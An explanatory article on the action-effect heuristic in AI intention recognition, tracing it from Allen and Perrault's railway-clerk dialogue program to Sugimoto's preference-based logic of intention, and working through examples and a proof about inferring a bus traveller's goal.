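# The action-effect heuristic: when an agent's goal can be inferred from the effects of its action

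## What is the action-effect heuristic, and where does it come from?

The action-effect heuristic is the rule of thumb that an agent who intends to perform an action also intends the action's typical effects. Observers can use it to infer what someone is trying to achieve. For example, a man who sees a woman board the bus to the museum concludes that she intends to be at the museum. He can infer this without being told, from what she did and what he knows about the bus.

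Here the woman is the agent, who acts, and the man is the observer, who draws the conclusion. A computer program can also be an observer. The agent's goal is the state of affairs she wants to bring about. An intention is something she has settled on doing (taking the bus) or achieving (being at the museum). An effect is a state of affairs that results from an action, and a precondition is one that must hold before the agent can perform it. Being at the stop is a precondition of taking the bus, and its effects are that the woman is at the museum and has less money.

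Researchers in artificial intelligence call the observer's task intention recognition. Han and Pereira, in *State-of-the-Art of Intention Recognition and its use in Decision Making*, describe it as inferring an agent's intention from its actions and their effects on the environment. They treat goal recognition as another name for the same task. In plan recognition, the observer also tries to infer the steps the agent intends to take to reach the goal. Programs of this kind have been used in story understanding, traffic monitoring and elderly care, among other fields.

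### Preconditions and effects

The practice of describing actions by preconditions and effects comes from automated planning. STRIPS, a planning program that Fikes and Nilsson published in 1971, represented each action as an operator, a procedure that changes the world and is labeled with what it requires and what it brings about. Perrault and Allen adopt this scheme in *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* and illustrate it with toy blocks. An agent can put one block on another if both are clear, and the effect is that the first is on the second. They add a "want precondition" for voluntary actions, which requires that the agent want to perform the action.

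A planning program works backwards through such descriptions from a goal. It looks for an action that has the goal among its effects, and if that action's preconditions do not yet hold, it makes them its next goals. An observer who sees an action and wants to infer its goal follows the same links in the other direction, from action to goal.

Sugimoto (1995), in *Formal Models of Dialogue Participants*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Tokyo, explains both notions through implication and time. A sentence is an effect of an action if the action implies it and comes before it. It is a precondition if the action implies it and comes after it. His example is an agent who believes

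eatSushi2 ⊃ spendMoney3 ∧ goSushiBar1

where the numbers stand for moments in time, ⊃ for "implies" and ∧ for "and". Going to the sushi bar at time 1 is then a precondition of eating sushi at time 2, and spending money at time 3 is an effect of it. Causation plays no part in this definition, and Sugimoto grants that the notions are ambiguous in causal and temporal respects. Read strictly, it would make nightfall an effect of an afternoon bus ride, provided the passenger is sure that night will fall.

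### The railway clerk

The heuristic entered artificial intelligence at the end of the 1970s through research on conversation. James Allen, then at the University of Rochester, and Raymond Perrault, at the University of Toronto, wanted to explain indirect speech acts, in which a speaker does one thing by way of another. "Can you pass the salt?" is literally a question about ability, but at the table it is nearly always a request. Allen and Perrault proposed that hearers treat an utterance like any other action, infer the plan behind it and help the speaker carry it out. In one of their examples, a customer asks a shop clerk where the steaks are, and the clerk replies, "How many do you want?" The reply makes sense only if the clerk has inferred that the customer wants steaks and has decided to fetch them for the customer.

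Allen wrote a program along these lines for his 1979 thesis. It acts as the clerk at a railway station's information booth, parsing simple English sentences and outputting the speech acts it recognises. Perrault and Allen chose the station because the conversations there are real but short, and the travellers have a limited set of goals. *Analyzing Intention in Utterances* (1980) gives a more detailed account.

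In 1979 Allen and Perrault, in *Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts*, stated the rule for a hearer S and a speaker A. When S takes A to want to do some action, "it is plausible that S believes that A wants to achieve the effects" of it. The later version by Perrault and Allen has the name "Action-effect rule" and a symbolic form:

B(S, W(A, X)) =i⇒ B(S, W(A, Y))

Here X is an action and Y is one of its effects. B(S, …) means that S believes something, W(A, …) means that A wants something, and the arrow with the letter i marks a plausible inference, which is weaker than a logical implication. Planners use the reverse rule, that an agent who wants Y will plausibly want to do X. Perrault and Allen use "want" and "intend" as synonyms. Sugimoto distinguishes them because people's desires can conflict, while the things an agent is actually going to achieve must be consistent.

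One of the program's exchanges illustrates the rule. A traveller asks, "Do you know when the Windsor train leaves?" and the clerk answers, "Yes, at 3:15." The literal question calls only for a yes or a no. Allen and Perrault give the following account of how the clerk comes to include the departure time.

1. From the literal meaning, the clerk gathers that the traveller wants to know whether the clerk knows the departure time.
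2. People who want to know whether something is true often want it to be true. So the traveller plausibly wants the clerk to know the departure time.
3. The clerk must know the time before he can tell it, which makes knowing it a precondition of telling it. So the traveller plausibly wants the clerk to tell it.
4. If the clerk tells the traveller the time, the effect is that the traveller knows it. By the action-effect rule, the traveller wants to know the departure time.

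The clerk's "yes" meets the goal in step 1, and "at 3:15" meets the goal in step 4. Allen and Perrault call such goals obstacles, meaning goals the speaker cannot easily achieve without help.

These inferences are uncertain. Step 2 has a counterpart in which the traveller wants the opposite to be true, and the clerk has to use the context to choose between them. A parent leaving a child at the station may ask the child the same question and want only a yes. Even when the clerk's conclusion is correct, the traveller's question can be understood in two ways. She may have asked a plain yes-or-no question, in which case the clerk is being helpful by adding the departure time, or she may have meant him to follow the whole chain of inferences, in which case she has made a request. If he can't give the time, he can simply answer a plain question, but he owes her some explanation if she has made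 a request.

Perrault and Allen write that their rules are "not to be interpreted as valid logical rules of inference". The rules only generate candidate plans, which a separate set of heuristics then rates. The program lowers a plan's rating if the preconditions of an action under way are false, if the agent cannot carry out a later action, or if the effects of a later action already hold or the agent does not want them. When several incompatible inferences start from the same point, the program divides the rating among them.

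The heuristic badly needs this filter. Kautz (1997), in *Plan Recognition*, points out that rules of this kind come from reversing sound implications. The sound implication that a plan entails an action becomes the unsound rule that the action "may" imply the plan. He says such rules generate "staggering numbers of possible plans", and the hard part is deciding which rules to apply.

One of the rating heuristics depends on which effects the agent wants, which is close to what the observer was trying to find out. The program therefore relied on assumptions about people's preferences from the beginning, but they were in its scoring procedure, not in the rule itself.

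### From behaviour to action, and from action to effect

A man on the pavement sees a woman step onto a bus and infers that she intends to ride it to the museum. From this he infers that she intends to be at the museum. He makes the two inferences so quickly that they look like one, but the action-effect heuristic covers only the second, from the intended action to its effect, and doesn't help him identify the action.

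The railway program had little trouble identifying the action. Perrault and Allen assume that nobody performs an action without wanting to perform it, and that everyone knows this, so anyone who sees an agent act can deduce that the agent wanted to act. The deduction is sound, but it depends on the assumption. That assumption is safe at an information booth, where people seldom ask about the Windsor train by accident, but less safe at a bus stop. The woman may have mistaken the museum bus for another one. Or she may be riding only as far as the library, two stops before the museum. The observer would then have seen her behaviour correctly but described her action wrongly, and applying the heuristic to "riding to the museum" would give him a goal that she never had.

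Sugimoto is more careful about what an observer can infer from an action. He assumes that an agent who chooses an action performs it, but he denies that an agent who performs an action must have chosen it. His reason is what philosophers call Buridan cases, after the donkey standing between two equally good piles of hay. Suppose two bus lines go to the museum and the woman, who likes them equally well, gets on whichever comes first. In Sugimoto's terms, she takes one of the lines but has chosen neither in particular. An observer may therefore conclude from an action only that the agent did not choose to refrain from it.

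Knowing for certain which action the agent intends is still not enough, because every action has effects that the agent could do without. Sugimoto points out that a person who takes the bus to the museum also ends up poorer by the fare. Allen and Perrault's rule refers to "the effects" of an action without distinguishing among them, so an observer who applies it mechanically will conclude that the passenger intends to spend money. But a passenger who would gladly ride for free intends to take the bus without intending to lose the fare.

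The same action can also serve many goals. Van Beek's *An Investigation of Probabilistic Interpretations of Heuristics in Plan Recognition* adapts an example from Kautz in which an observer sees somebody get a gun. The person may be going hunting or about to rob a bank. Using the heuristic, the observer would infer that the person intends to have a gun. That is probably right, but it does little to help the observer decide whether to call the police, because a hunter and a robber would both intend to have one.

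Han and Pereira give the example of an elderly woman who lives alone with an assistant system. The system detects that she is looking for something in the living room, which could be a book, a drink or the light switch. Looking has no typical result that would favour one of these, so the system has to use other evidence, such as whether the light is on and whether she likes reading. Han and Pereira see this as a general weakness of methods that check only whether an intention is consistent with the observed actions, because such methods cannot directly choose between intentions that all pass the check.

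### Sugimoto's question

By the time of Sugimoto's thesis, programs that interpret dialogue widely used the Action-Effect Rule, together with a companion rule that leads from preconditions to actions. He thought formal work on why such rules should hold had made little progress. He therefore asked what must be true of an agent's preferences for the rule to be valid, so that the intended effect follows from the intended action. He returned to the underlying theory in a 2000 conference paper, *A Preference-Based Theory of Intention*.

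Sugimoto uses "preference" broadly, to cover rankings of outcomes by how much someone wants them and by how likely someone thinks they are. Both matter for recognising intentions, because the agent wants some outcomes more than others, and the observer considers some intentions more likely than others.

His reasons for asking were partly practical. In the systems of the time, preferences were built into the inference procedures of separate modules, where other modules could not use them and programmers found them hard to maintain. In his example, somebody says, "I want to go to the museum," intending to go inside and knowing that the nearest museum is closed today. A module that interprets words will favour the nearest museum, while a module that recognises plans will favour one that is open. The conflict can be resolved only if both modules' preferences are in a common, explicit form. Explicit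 preferences would also let a designer add facts about a particular domain, such as people's tendency to avoid crowded restaurants, which Kautz's earlier formal model could not express.

Spelling out the conditions also lets a designer check whether a heuristic suits the domain. Van Beek makes this case for four other heuristics, all used to choose between rival plans. Assuming the program knows every possible plan, he found that probability theory justifies these heuristics if and only if any two basic plans that share a step are equally likely. If a person gets a gun and goes to the bank, for example, the heuristics favour robbery because a single plan then explains both actions. But if the observer learns that the person is a police officer, a hunting trip and a cheque to cash may well be the better explanation.

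Sugimoto's test case is a trip to a museum. The observer already knows that another person intends to go there by bus, that he could also walk, and that he regards either journey as a burden, one he would rather skip if everything else, including his being at the museum, stayed the same. Since he doesn't ride the bus for its own sake, he must want something that the ride brings about. The ride's only effect in this example is his presence at the museum, so that must be his goal. If the fare is counted as another effect, the observer needs to know more about his preferences.

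## What does it mean to intend something, in terms of preferences?

The observer's conclusion about the museum trip depended on what the traveller believed, wanted and intended. Sugimoto defines belief, desire and intention exactly in terms of the agent's two rankings of outcomes, one by likelihood and one by desirability. Anyone who knows both rankings can work out what the agent intends.

### Two rankings of possible worlds

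A possible world is one complete way things might turn out. It makes every basic sentence in the model, such as "she takes the bus" or "the museum is open", either true or false, so two basic sentences allow four worlds. The agent's knowledge rules out some of these worlds. She ranks the rest by how plausible she finds them and by how much she wants them, which Sugimoto calls the plausibility order and the desirability order. The two orders are independent, since people often expect things they don't want.

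Both orders are partial, so the agent need not rank every pair of worlds. If she ranks world A above B and B above C, she also ranks A above C, but she may have no view on how A compares with D.

Decision theory instead gives each world a probability and a utility, a number for how good it is. Sugimoto doubts that people assign a definite value to every world, and notes that an agent may never think to compare two worlds that have little in common. A designer will also find it easier to write down a few comparisons than a consistent set of numbers. But without numbers, the agent cannot weigh a small chance of a large loss against a small, certain loss. Under Sugimoto's definitions, a homeowner who thinks a fire implausible would never insure her house, because the premium is wasted in all the worlds she takes seriously. He accepts that his theory cannot accommodate expected utility and describes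 it as a first approximation.

### Belief, choice and intention

The most plausible worlds are those that have no world above them in the plausibility order. Sugimoto uses them to define three attitudes:

- The agent believes a sentence if it is true in all the most plausible worlds.
- The agent chooses a sentence if it is true in all the most desirable of the most plausible worlds.
- The agent intends a sentence if she chooses it and it is also false in all the least desirable of the most plausible worlds.

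The woman at the bus stop can know that buses sometimes break down and still believe that hers will reach the museum, as long as it does in all her most plausible worlds. If she then learns that it has broken down, this rules out those worlds, less plausible ones take their place, and she gives up the belief. Sugimoto assumes that an agent's knowledge only grows and that her two orders stay fixed, so her beliefs and intentions change only when she learns something.

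Choice is broader here than in everyday speech. Everything the agent believes counts as a choice, because a sentence that is true in all the most plausible worlds is also true in the best of them. Whatever follows from her choices is also a choice. If the woman chooses to take the bus and believes that passengers pay, she also chooses to pay the fare, although she would rather keep the money. An agent can even choose that tomorrow be sunny, although Sugimoto admits that the agent can do nothing about the weather.

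The definition is meant to make an intention a desirable choice. Because it is hard to say exactly when a sentence is desirable, the last clause requires only that the sentence not be bad for the agent. If a sentence is true in one of the worst worlds, the agent might make it true and end up in that world. She has no reason to pursue it, since doing so might improve nothing.

An agent who ranks none of the most plausible worlds above any other therefore intends nothing. Each of those worlds is then both a best world and a worst one, so an intended sentence would have to be both true and false in it, which is impossible.

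### The paperback and the magazine

In Sugimoto's main example, a man goes to a bookshop because he would like to buy a paperback and a magazine. He finds the four possible worlds equally plausible. Buying both items is best for him and buying neither is worst. The two worlds in which he buys only one item fall in between, and he ranks neither above the other.

| World | Rank | "He buys the paperback" | "He buys the magazine" | "He buys both or neither" |
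|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | best | true | true | true |
| Paperback only | middle | true | false | false |
| Magazine only | middle | false | true | false |
| Neither | worst | false | false | true |

The man intends to buy the paperback, because he buys it in the best world and not in the worst. The same is true of the magazine. He does not intend "both or neither". It follows logically from "both", which makes it one of his choices, but it is also true in the worst world, where he leaves the shop with nothing.

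The same clause explains a case that Sugimoto mentions only briefly. Someone who intends to go to the library need not intend "the library or the zoo", even though going to the library makes that sentence true. Suppose she prefers the library to staying at home, and staying at home to the zoo. "The library or the zoo" is true in her best world, but also in her worst, where she goes to the zoo, so she does not intend it. If she preferred the zoo to staying at home, staying at home would be her worst world, and she would intend "the library or the zoo". A definition that made people intend every logical consequence of their intentions would wrongly imply that anyone who intended to visit the library also intended to visit it or burn it down.

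### What follows from the definition

Sugimoto proves several general properties of intention, most of which follow quickly from the definition. An agent never intends what she already believes to be true, because it is true in all the most plausible worlds, including the worst of them. She never intends what she believes to be false, because it is false in the best worlds. Her intentions are consistent with one another, because everything she intends is true in every best world. If she intends each of two things, she also intends to achieve both and to achieve at least one.

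The proof of the first property applies to sentences about the future as well as the past. The property is plausible for the past, because nobody sets out to achieve what has already happened. But it also implies that a woman who is sure she will take the bus tomorrow does not intend to take it, because she already believes that she will. In ordinary life, people are often sure that they will do what they intend, so the definition fits best when the agent regards the matter as still open.

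The definition also implies that if an agent believes two sentences are true in exactly the same cases, she intends both or neither. This is because the definition considers only the most plausible worlds, and the two sentences agree in all of them. This is a problem for side effects. If a passenger believes that she will pay the fare if and only if she reaches the museum, and she intends to reach the museum, the definition implies that she also intends to pay the fare.

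Intending a combination does not imply intending its parts. A shopper who intends to buy a pair of shoes does not necessarily intend to buy the left one. If her worst outcome is coming home with only one shoe, left or right, then "she buys the left shoe" is true in one of her worst worlds.

People also speak of intending things they want only for the sake of something else. Someone who wants to eat sushi says she intends to go to the sushi bar, although she would gain nothing by going there without money for a meal. Sugimoto calls this a generalized intention. It covers anything the agent believes is necessary for what she intends, as long as it comes no later than the intended event and she doesn't already believe it to be true. Going to the sushi bar is therefore a generalized intention, but spending money is not, because it comes after the meal.

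### Preferences between sentences

Sugimoto builds the two orders from preferences between sentences, such as "I prefer sushi to soba", so the designer of a system does not have to rank the worlds one by one. In his logic, preferring one sentence to another means ranking worlds where only the preferred sentence is true above worlds where only the other is true. This leaves open how much else may differ between the worlds, so he distinguishes two main kinds of preference about what the agent wants.

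An unconditional preference covers all such pairs among the most plausible worlds. A person who unconditionally prefers not being hungry ranks every world in which she is not hungry above every world in which she is, however much time and money she spends on the meal. An all-else-equal preference compares only worlds that agree on every other basic sentence. If she prefers not being hungry only when all else is equal, she would accept a free meal that took no effort, but we can't infer whether she would pay for one.

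An unconditional preference can determine what someone intends. Suppose someone unconditionally prefers not being hungry, and doesn't yet believe either that she will be hungry or that she won't. Then she isn't hungry in any of the best worlds and is hungry in all of the worst ones, so she intends not to be hungry. An all-else-equal preference is weaker. The museum traveller prefers, all else equal, to skip the bus ride, but he takes the bus anyway. Sugimoto relies on such preferences when he proves that an observer can infer the effect from the action.

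The ranking in the bookshop comes from two all-else-equal preferences, one for buying the paperback over not buying it and one for buying the magazine over not buying it. The paperback preference places "both" above "magazine only" and "paperback only" above "neither", while the magazine preference also places "both" above "paperback only" and "magazine only" above "neither".

When preferences conflict, the agent follows the one with higher priority. For example, someone who dislikes crowded restaurants and prefers sushi to soba may have to choose between a quiet soba shop and a crowded sushi bar. She will choose the soba shop if avoiding crowds matters more to her, and the sushi bar if the food matters more.

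All-else-equal preferences leave many pairs of worlds unranked, which can have odd results. Suppose the bookshop closes when it rains, and the customer thinks rain and dry weather are equally plausible. The rainy world, where he can buy nothing, differs from all the others in its weather, so neither of his preferences compares it with any of them. Since no world is better or worse than it, it is both a best world and a worst one, and by Sugimoto's definition the customer intends nothing. If the designer adds that the customer prefers dry weather, the rainy world drops to the bottom of the ranking and he again intends to buy both items. But he then also "intends" that it stay dry, because it is dry in his best world and not in his worst.

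People don't usually speak of intending the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes an argument that every intention is an intention to do something, so intending that something be the case amounts to intending to bring it about. Some philosophers reject this argument, but it captures what is missing in the rain example, where the customer wants dry weather but can do nothing to produce it. Sugimoto remarks that one could tie choice more closely to action if necessary, but he does not do so.

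### Defining intention by persistence

Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, divides logics of intention into those that treat it as a basic notion and those that define it in simpler terms. Sugimoto's logic is of the second kind, and so is the earlier one of Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*. They define an intention as a goal that the agent will not give up too easily. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, give their definition in a slightly simplified form with three steps:

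1. The agent has an achievement goal if she prefers that a sentence eventually be true and believes that it is false now.
2. The goal is persistent if she will keep it until she believes either that she has achieved it or that it will never come true.
3. She has an intention if, in addition, she believes that some action of her own will bring it about.

"Prefers" has a technical meaning here. The agent selects some of the worlds compatible with her beliefs and prefers whatever is true in all the selected worlds. This is close to what Sugimoto calls choice. His definition of intention does not include the requirement that she expect to act, and that requirement would prevent the customer from intending dry weather.

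Cohen and Levesque wanted to show how agents can foresee side effects without intending them all. In the standard example, as Meyer and colleagues explain, a man intends to go to the dentist and believes that it will hurt, but it does not follow that he intends to be in pain. Persistence helps to explain why. If he hears that the dentist will use an anaesthetic, he will stop expecting pain and drop it from his goals, even though he has not suffered it and does not think it impossible. Pain was therefore never a persistent goal.

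Sugimoto objects that this does not work for purely logical consequences. The man can learn that dentists need not hurt, but going to the library logically entails going to the library or the zoo, so nobody can learn otherwise. As long as someone has the goal of going to the library, she also has the weaker goal of going to the library or the zoo. Sugimoto concludes that persistent goals essentially include their logical consequences.

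Sugimoto also thinks Cohen and Levesque require too much persistence. Suppose the customer in the bookshop finds he can't afford both items. If he prefers the paperback, he gives up the magazine, even though he could still buy it. By their definition, he never intended to buy the magazine. They also offer a version in which a goal need persist only while some stated condition holds, but Sugimoto doubts that anyone could list all the relevant conditions in a real situation.

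He finds a weaker sort of persistence in the stability of the agent's preferences. If the customer learns that the paperback has sold out, he will again intend to buy the magazine, because he has wanted it all along. Sugimoto proves a general result for agents who find all worlds equally plausible. If such an agent drops an intention because she has learned something that makes it harder to achieve, though still possible, she could always learn something further that rules out some of the alternatives and restores the intention. Among an agent's choices, only her intentions have this property. "Both or neither" lacks it because, once the customer cannot afford both items, the sentence is true only if he buys nothing, and he will not choose that while he can still buy something.

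### Representing intentions directly

Konolige and Pollack (1993), in *A Representationalist Theory of Intention*, reject the logic of most earlier theories, which defines an attitude by what holds throughout some set of possible worlds. They represent intentions directly, as parts of an agent's cognitive structure, and argue that the result is much simpler. Sugimoto grants that they avoid unwanted logical consequences, but he objects that their model does not explain how intentions change. A designer would have to supply the rules for change from outside and could not use the model to study persistence. Direct representation can also allow for change, however. Hunsberger and Ortiz (2008), in *Dynamic intention structures I*, developed a theory for intentions that start out incomplete and that agents fill in over time.

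Sugimoto's other criticism is that neither Konolige and Pollack nor Cohen and Levesque relate intentions to the agent's preferences. The observer of the museum trip needed to know these preferences to infer the traveller's goal.

### Intention as commitment

Michael Bratman had already argued, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), that an intention involves a commitment to act, so no combination of beliefs and desires amounts to one. In the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, intention "is not merely predominant desire". Meyer and colleagues illustrate his view with a lecturer who is due to speak in Amsterdam tomorrow. If he intends to go, he cancels other plans and makes sure his laptop is in his bag. Once he has decided to drive, it is no longer rational for him to study the train timetable. People have too little time to work out the best course of action at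 every moment, so they settle some questions in advance and resist reopening them.

Logicians were divided over Bratman's argument. Rao and Georgeff, in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), follow him in giving intention the same standing as belief and desire, so their agents' intentions do not reduce to either. Cohen and Levesque also set out to formalise his theory, but they define intention in simpler terms, which Meyer and colleagues find surprising given his argument.

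Sugimoto accepts Bratman's argument and agrees that, because people's time and reasoning are limited, their actions do not always match their preferences. But he replies that preferences mainly determine which intentions people adopt and abandon, so his definition captures most aspects of a rational agent's intentions. His reply is reasonable when one option is clearly best, because an agent who sticks to her plan and one who recalculates it every minute will then usually do the same thing.

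The reply is less convincing when two options are equally good. Suppose the lecturer likes driving and taking the train equally well. In Sugimoto's logic he intends to go by car or by train, and because his preferences are fixed, he cannot come to intend one in particular unless he learns something new. A real lecturer would decide to drive and fill the tank the night before. A neighbour who saw him at the petrol station would correctly conclude that he intended to drive, but Sugimoto's model of him would contain no such intention. Adding the decision to what the lecturer knows would not help, because he would then believe that he was going to drive, and by Sugimoto's theorem he could not intend it.

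## Which preferences make the inference from action to effect valid?

In the museum trip example, a traveller intends to take the bus, and an observer wants to know whether he also intends to be at the museum. Theorem 14.8 of Sugimoto's thesis gives conditions under which the observer can be certain that he does. These conditions concern what the traveller believes about the journey and how he feels about riding and walking.

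### The theorem

The model contains three basic sentences: the traveller takes the bus, he walks, and he is at the museum afterwards. The observer knows five things about him. Below, Bel means the traveller believes something, Int means he intends it, and ≻ means he prefers one sentence to another, all else equal. The sign ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or".

| What the observer knows | In symbols |
|---|---|
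| He believes that taking the bus or walking will get him to the museum | Bel(bus ∨ walk ⊃ museum) |
| All else equal, he would rather not take the bus | ¬bus ≻ bus |
| All else equal, he would rather not walk | ¬walk ≻ walk |
| All else equal, he would rather do neither than both | ¬bus ∧ ¬walk ≻ bus ∧ walk |
| He intends to take the bus | Int(bus) |

From these facts the observer can draw three conclusions:

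- The traveller believes that he will be at the museum only if he takes the bus or walks: Bel(museum ⊃ bus ∨ walk).
- All else equal, he prefers taking the bus to walking: bus ≻ walk.
- If he does not rule out doing both, he intends to be at the museum: ¬Bel(bus ⊃ ¬walk) ⊃ Int(museum).

The last conclusion is the action-effect heuristic with a proviso attached. "Doing both" could mean riding part of the way and walking the rest.

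This inference is a deduction, whereas Perrault and Allen offered their rule only as a plausible inference. The deduction's conclusions hold for every state of mind that fits the five facts, so the observer doesn't need to assume anything about which preferences people usually have.

### The proof

With three basic sentences, there are eight worlds. The traveller believes that either journey will get him to the museum, so the three worlds in which he travels without arriving are not among his most plausible, which leaves five.

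| World | Takes the bus | Walks | At the museum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | yes | no | yes |
| Walk | no | yes | yes |
| Both | yes | yes | yes |
| There anyway | no | no | yes |
| Home | no | no | no |

He may find some of these implausible too, and the proof shows that "There anyway" must be one of them.

His reluctance to ride puts There anyway above Bus, and Walk above Both. His reluctance to walk puts There anyway above Walk, and Bus above Both. His reluctance to do both puts There anyway above Both. These preferences don't determine where Home ranks, because an all-else-equal preference about travel never compares a world where he is at the museum with one where he isn't, and Home is the only one of the five where he isn't. The observer has to infer Home's rank from the traveller's intention to take the bus.

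By Sugimoto's definition, that intention means the traveller rides in all the best of his most plausible worlds and in none of the worst. If he found There anyway plausible, neither Bus nor Both could be a best world, because There anyway ranks above them. Those are the only two worlds in which he rides, so he would ride in none of the best worlds, which contradicts the definition. He therefore finds There anyway implausible, which means he believes he will not be at the museum unless he rides or walks.

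Next, suppose he finds both Bus and Walk plausible. Walk contains no ride, so it is not a best world, and some best world ranks above it. That world must be Bus or Both, and Both ranks below Walk, so the better world is Bus. He therefore prefers the bus to walking.

With the proviso added, the traveller does not rule out doing both, so Both is among his most plausible worlds. He rides the bus in that world, so it cannot be a worst world, and some other world must rank below it. Bus and Walk rank above it, so the lower world must be Home. Home is therefore below all three others and is the only worst world. The traveller is not at the museum in Home, but he is there in every best world, because every best world contains a bus ride. So he intends to be at the museum.

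If the traveller finds all four remaining worlds plausible, the observer now knows his complete ranking of them: Bus, Walk, Both, Home. The observer started out knowing nothing about how much the traveller wanted to be at the museum, and can now conclude that he would rather both ride and walk than stay at home.

The conclusion that he sees no other way of being at the museum implies that he does not think he could take a taxi or get a lift from a friend. Sugimoto assumes in these examples that the language contains only the basic sentences he lists, here three, so "There anyway" covers every way of being at the museum without the bus or a walk. Real passengers often know that they could take a taxi and choose the bus because it is cheaper. Such a passenger does not prefer every world without the ride to the corresponding world with it, so the theorem does not apply to him until the designer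 adds taxis and their cost to the model.

### Which conditions the proof needs

If the traveller does not believe that the bus goes to the museum, being there does not count as an effect of the ride. A man who takes the bus home from the museum may dislike riding and walking as much as the traveller does, and he intends to ride, but he does not intend to be at the museum. The inference depends on the traveller's belief, which may be false. If the bus has been rerouted without his knowledge, he still intends to be at the museum.

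The observer must also know that the traveller *intends* to take the bus. Seeing him take it isn't enough because, according to Sugimoto, someone who performs an action may only have failed to choose against it. For example, suppose a traveller finds the bus and the walk equally tiresome, and either is worth the trouble but not both. The logic uses only the order of his preferences, but numbers make the example easier to check. If being at the museum adds 3 to an option's score and each journey subtracts 2, then Bus and Walk score 1, Home scores 0 and Both scores −1.

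If this traveller boards a bus, the observer can still infer that he finds the world There anyway implausible. If it were plausible, it would outrank every world with a ride, but at least one world with a ride must be among the best. The other two conclusions fail. He doesn't prefer the bus to walking, and the definition doesn't count being at the museum as something he intends, because he is there in his worst world, Both. It doesn't count taking the bus as something he intends either.

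The theorem does not require the traveller to be reluctant to walk. The proof used that reluctance only to rank Bus above Both, and the argument works without that step. Whatever he thinks of walking, some worst world must rank below Both, and it cannot contain a ride. His reluctance to ride ranks Walk above Both, so the worst world must be Home. The theorem therefore also applies to someone who enjoys a stroll at the end of the ride.

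The traveller's reluctance to do both matters in one unusual situation. Suppose he thinks he will ride only if he also walks, perhaps because the bus stops on the far side of a park, and will walk only if he rides. His most plausible worlds are then Both, There anyway and Home. His separate attitudes to riding and walking do not determine how he ranks any two of these, because Both differs from the other two in both riding and walking, and There anyway differs from Home only in whether he is at the museum. He might love the outing but care nothing for the museum, and so rank Both first and the other two equally. He would then intend to take the bus but not to be at the museum, because he is also at the museum in There anyway, which is one of his worst worlds. An observer who knows that the traveller would rather do neither than both can rule this case out.

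### A passenger who enjoys the ride

The reluctance to ride is essential. Suppose a bus enthusiast gets 1 from a ride, loses 2 from a walk, doesn't care about the museum and finds all five worlds plausible. Bus scores 1, Home and There anyway score 0, Both scores −1 and Walk scores −2. He rides in his best world and not in his worst, so he intends to take the bus. He is at the museum in both his best world and his worst, so by the definition he does not intend to be there. This is correct, since he doesn't care about the museum. He meets every condition of the theorem except the reluctance to ride, including the proviso, yet an observer who applied the heuristic would wrongly infer that he intends to be at the museum.

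Sugimoto expects such people to be exceptions. He argues that most actions take some physical or mental effort, so agents generally prefer not to perform an action if its effects are already in place. Some evidence about journeys comes from the teleportation test, a survey question used in research on travel behaviour, which asks people whether they would transport themselves instantly to their destination if they could. Humagain and Singleton explain in *Investigating Individuals Teleportation Preferences* that a "yes" indicates that the person regards travel only as a means of getting somewhere, and a "no" that the person finds some benefit in travelling or in what can be done on the way. To answer, people must compare Bus with There anyway, the first comparison the proof relies on.

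Bellis (2020) reports in *Bicycle commuters experience joy, but motorists would rather teleport* on a survey of 648 people in Portland, Oregon. Most drivers and public transport users said they would teleport to work if they could, compared with only 34 percent of cyclists and 27 percent of pedestrians. Most of these pedestrians, then, lack the reluctance to walk that Sugimoto attributes to his traveller. This has little effect on the theorem, because the proof doesn't need to assume that reluctance.

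In *How real is a reported desire to travel for its own sake?*, Russell and Mokhtarian discuss a New Zealand survey of 1,039 bus and train passengers, 66 percent of whom said they would have teleported that day if they could. The rest said no or were unsure, so an observer who assumed that every passenger would rather skip the journey could be wrong about as many as a third of them. People on an outing to a museum may also enjoy the journey more than people going to work.

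Russell and Mokhtarian also found that only 18 percent of the same passengers considered their time on board wasted, which seems inconsistent with wanting to teleport. In a second New Zealand survey, of 512 commuters, 79 percent would have teleported but only 3 percent gave zero minutes as their ideal commute. One explanation they suggest is that someone with a 45-minute commute and an ideal of 10 minutes might well prefer no journey to the present one. If that is right, the "yes" answers are still good evidence for the theorem's condition, which compares this particular ride with no ride. But some interviewees who first said yes had second thoughts when they considered what they would lose, such as a chance to relax or talk to other passengers.

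A passenger who enjoys the ride may also want to be at the museum. If being there is worth 5 to him, Bus scores 6 and Home, at 0, becomes his only worst world. He then intends to be at the museum, although he would refuse to teleport there. So the theorem's conditions are sufficient for the inference but not necessary. An observer who learns that somebody likes riding buses can no longer deduce his goal from the theorem, but the heuristic may still give the right answer.

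### A passenger who would rather stay at home than walk

The thesis states the proviso about doing both but gives no example of what happens without it, though one follows from the definitions. Suppose a traveller is sure that he will not both ride the bus and walk, and believes he must do one of them to be at the museum. His most plausible worlds are Bus, Walk and Home. He is glad to visit the museum by bus, but the walk is so long that he would rather stay at home, so he ranks the worlds, from best to worst, Bus, Home, Walk.

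By the definition, he intends to take the bus, because he rides in the best world and not in the worst. His dislikes are consistent with the theorem's conditions, because no two of the three worlds are alike in every respect that his all-else-equal preferences hold fixed. But the definition also implies that he does not intend to be at the museum, because he is there in Walk, his worst world. By common sense, he obviously does intend to be there, since he is putting up with a bus ride in order to get to the museum. His dislike of a long walk has no bearing on his reason for riding.

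Sugimoto included the clause about worst worlds because someone who pursues a sentence true in a worst world might end up in that world and be no better off. This makes sense when the agent cannot control how the sentence comes true, but the traveller can. He will be at the museum because he took the bus, so pursuing that goal carries no risk that he will end up walking.

The definition works only if the plausible worlds include options that the agent will turn down. One could defend it by saying that somebody who would never walk to the museum should regard Walk as implausible, which would leave only Bus and Home, so he would intend to be at the museum. But he isn't going to stay at home either, so he should also regard Home as implausible. Bus would then be his only plausible world, he would already believe that he was going to ride, and he would intend nothing. There is no clear reason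 to include staying at home and leave out walking.

This difficulty is hard to fix because the same ranking gave a welcome result earlier. The woman who ranked the library above staying at home, and staying at home above the zoo, did not intend "the library or the zoo". The traveller's case has the same structure, with the bus ride in place of the library and the walk in place of the zoo. He believes that he will be at the museum if and only if he takes the bus or walks, so the definition has to treat "he is at the museum" and "he takes the bus or walks" alike. It therefore cannot count being at the museum as an intention without also counting the artificial "bus or walk".

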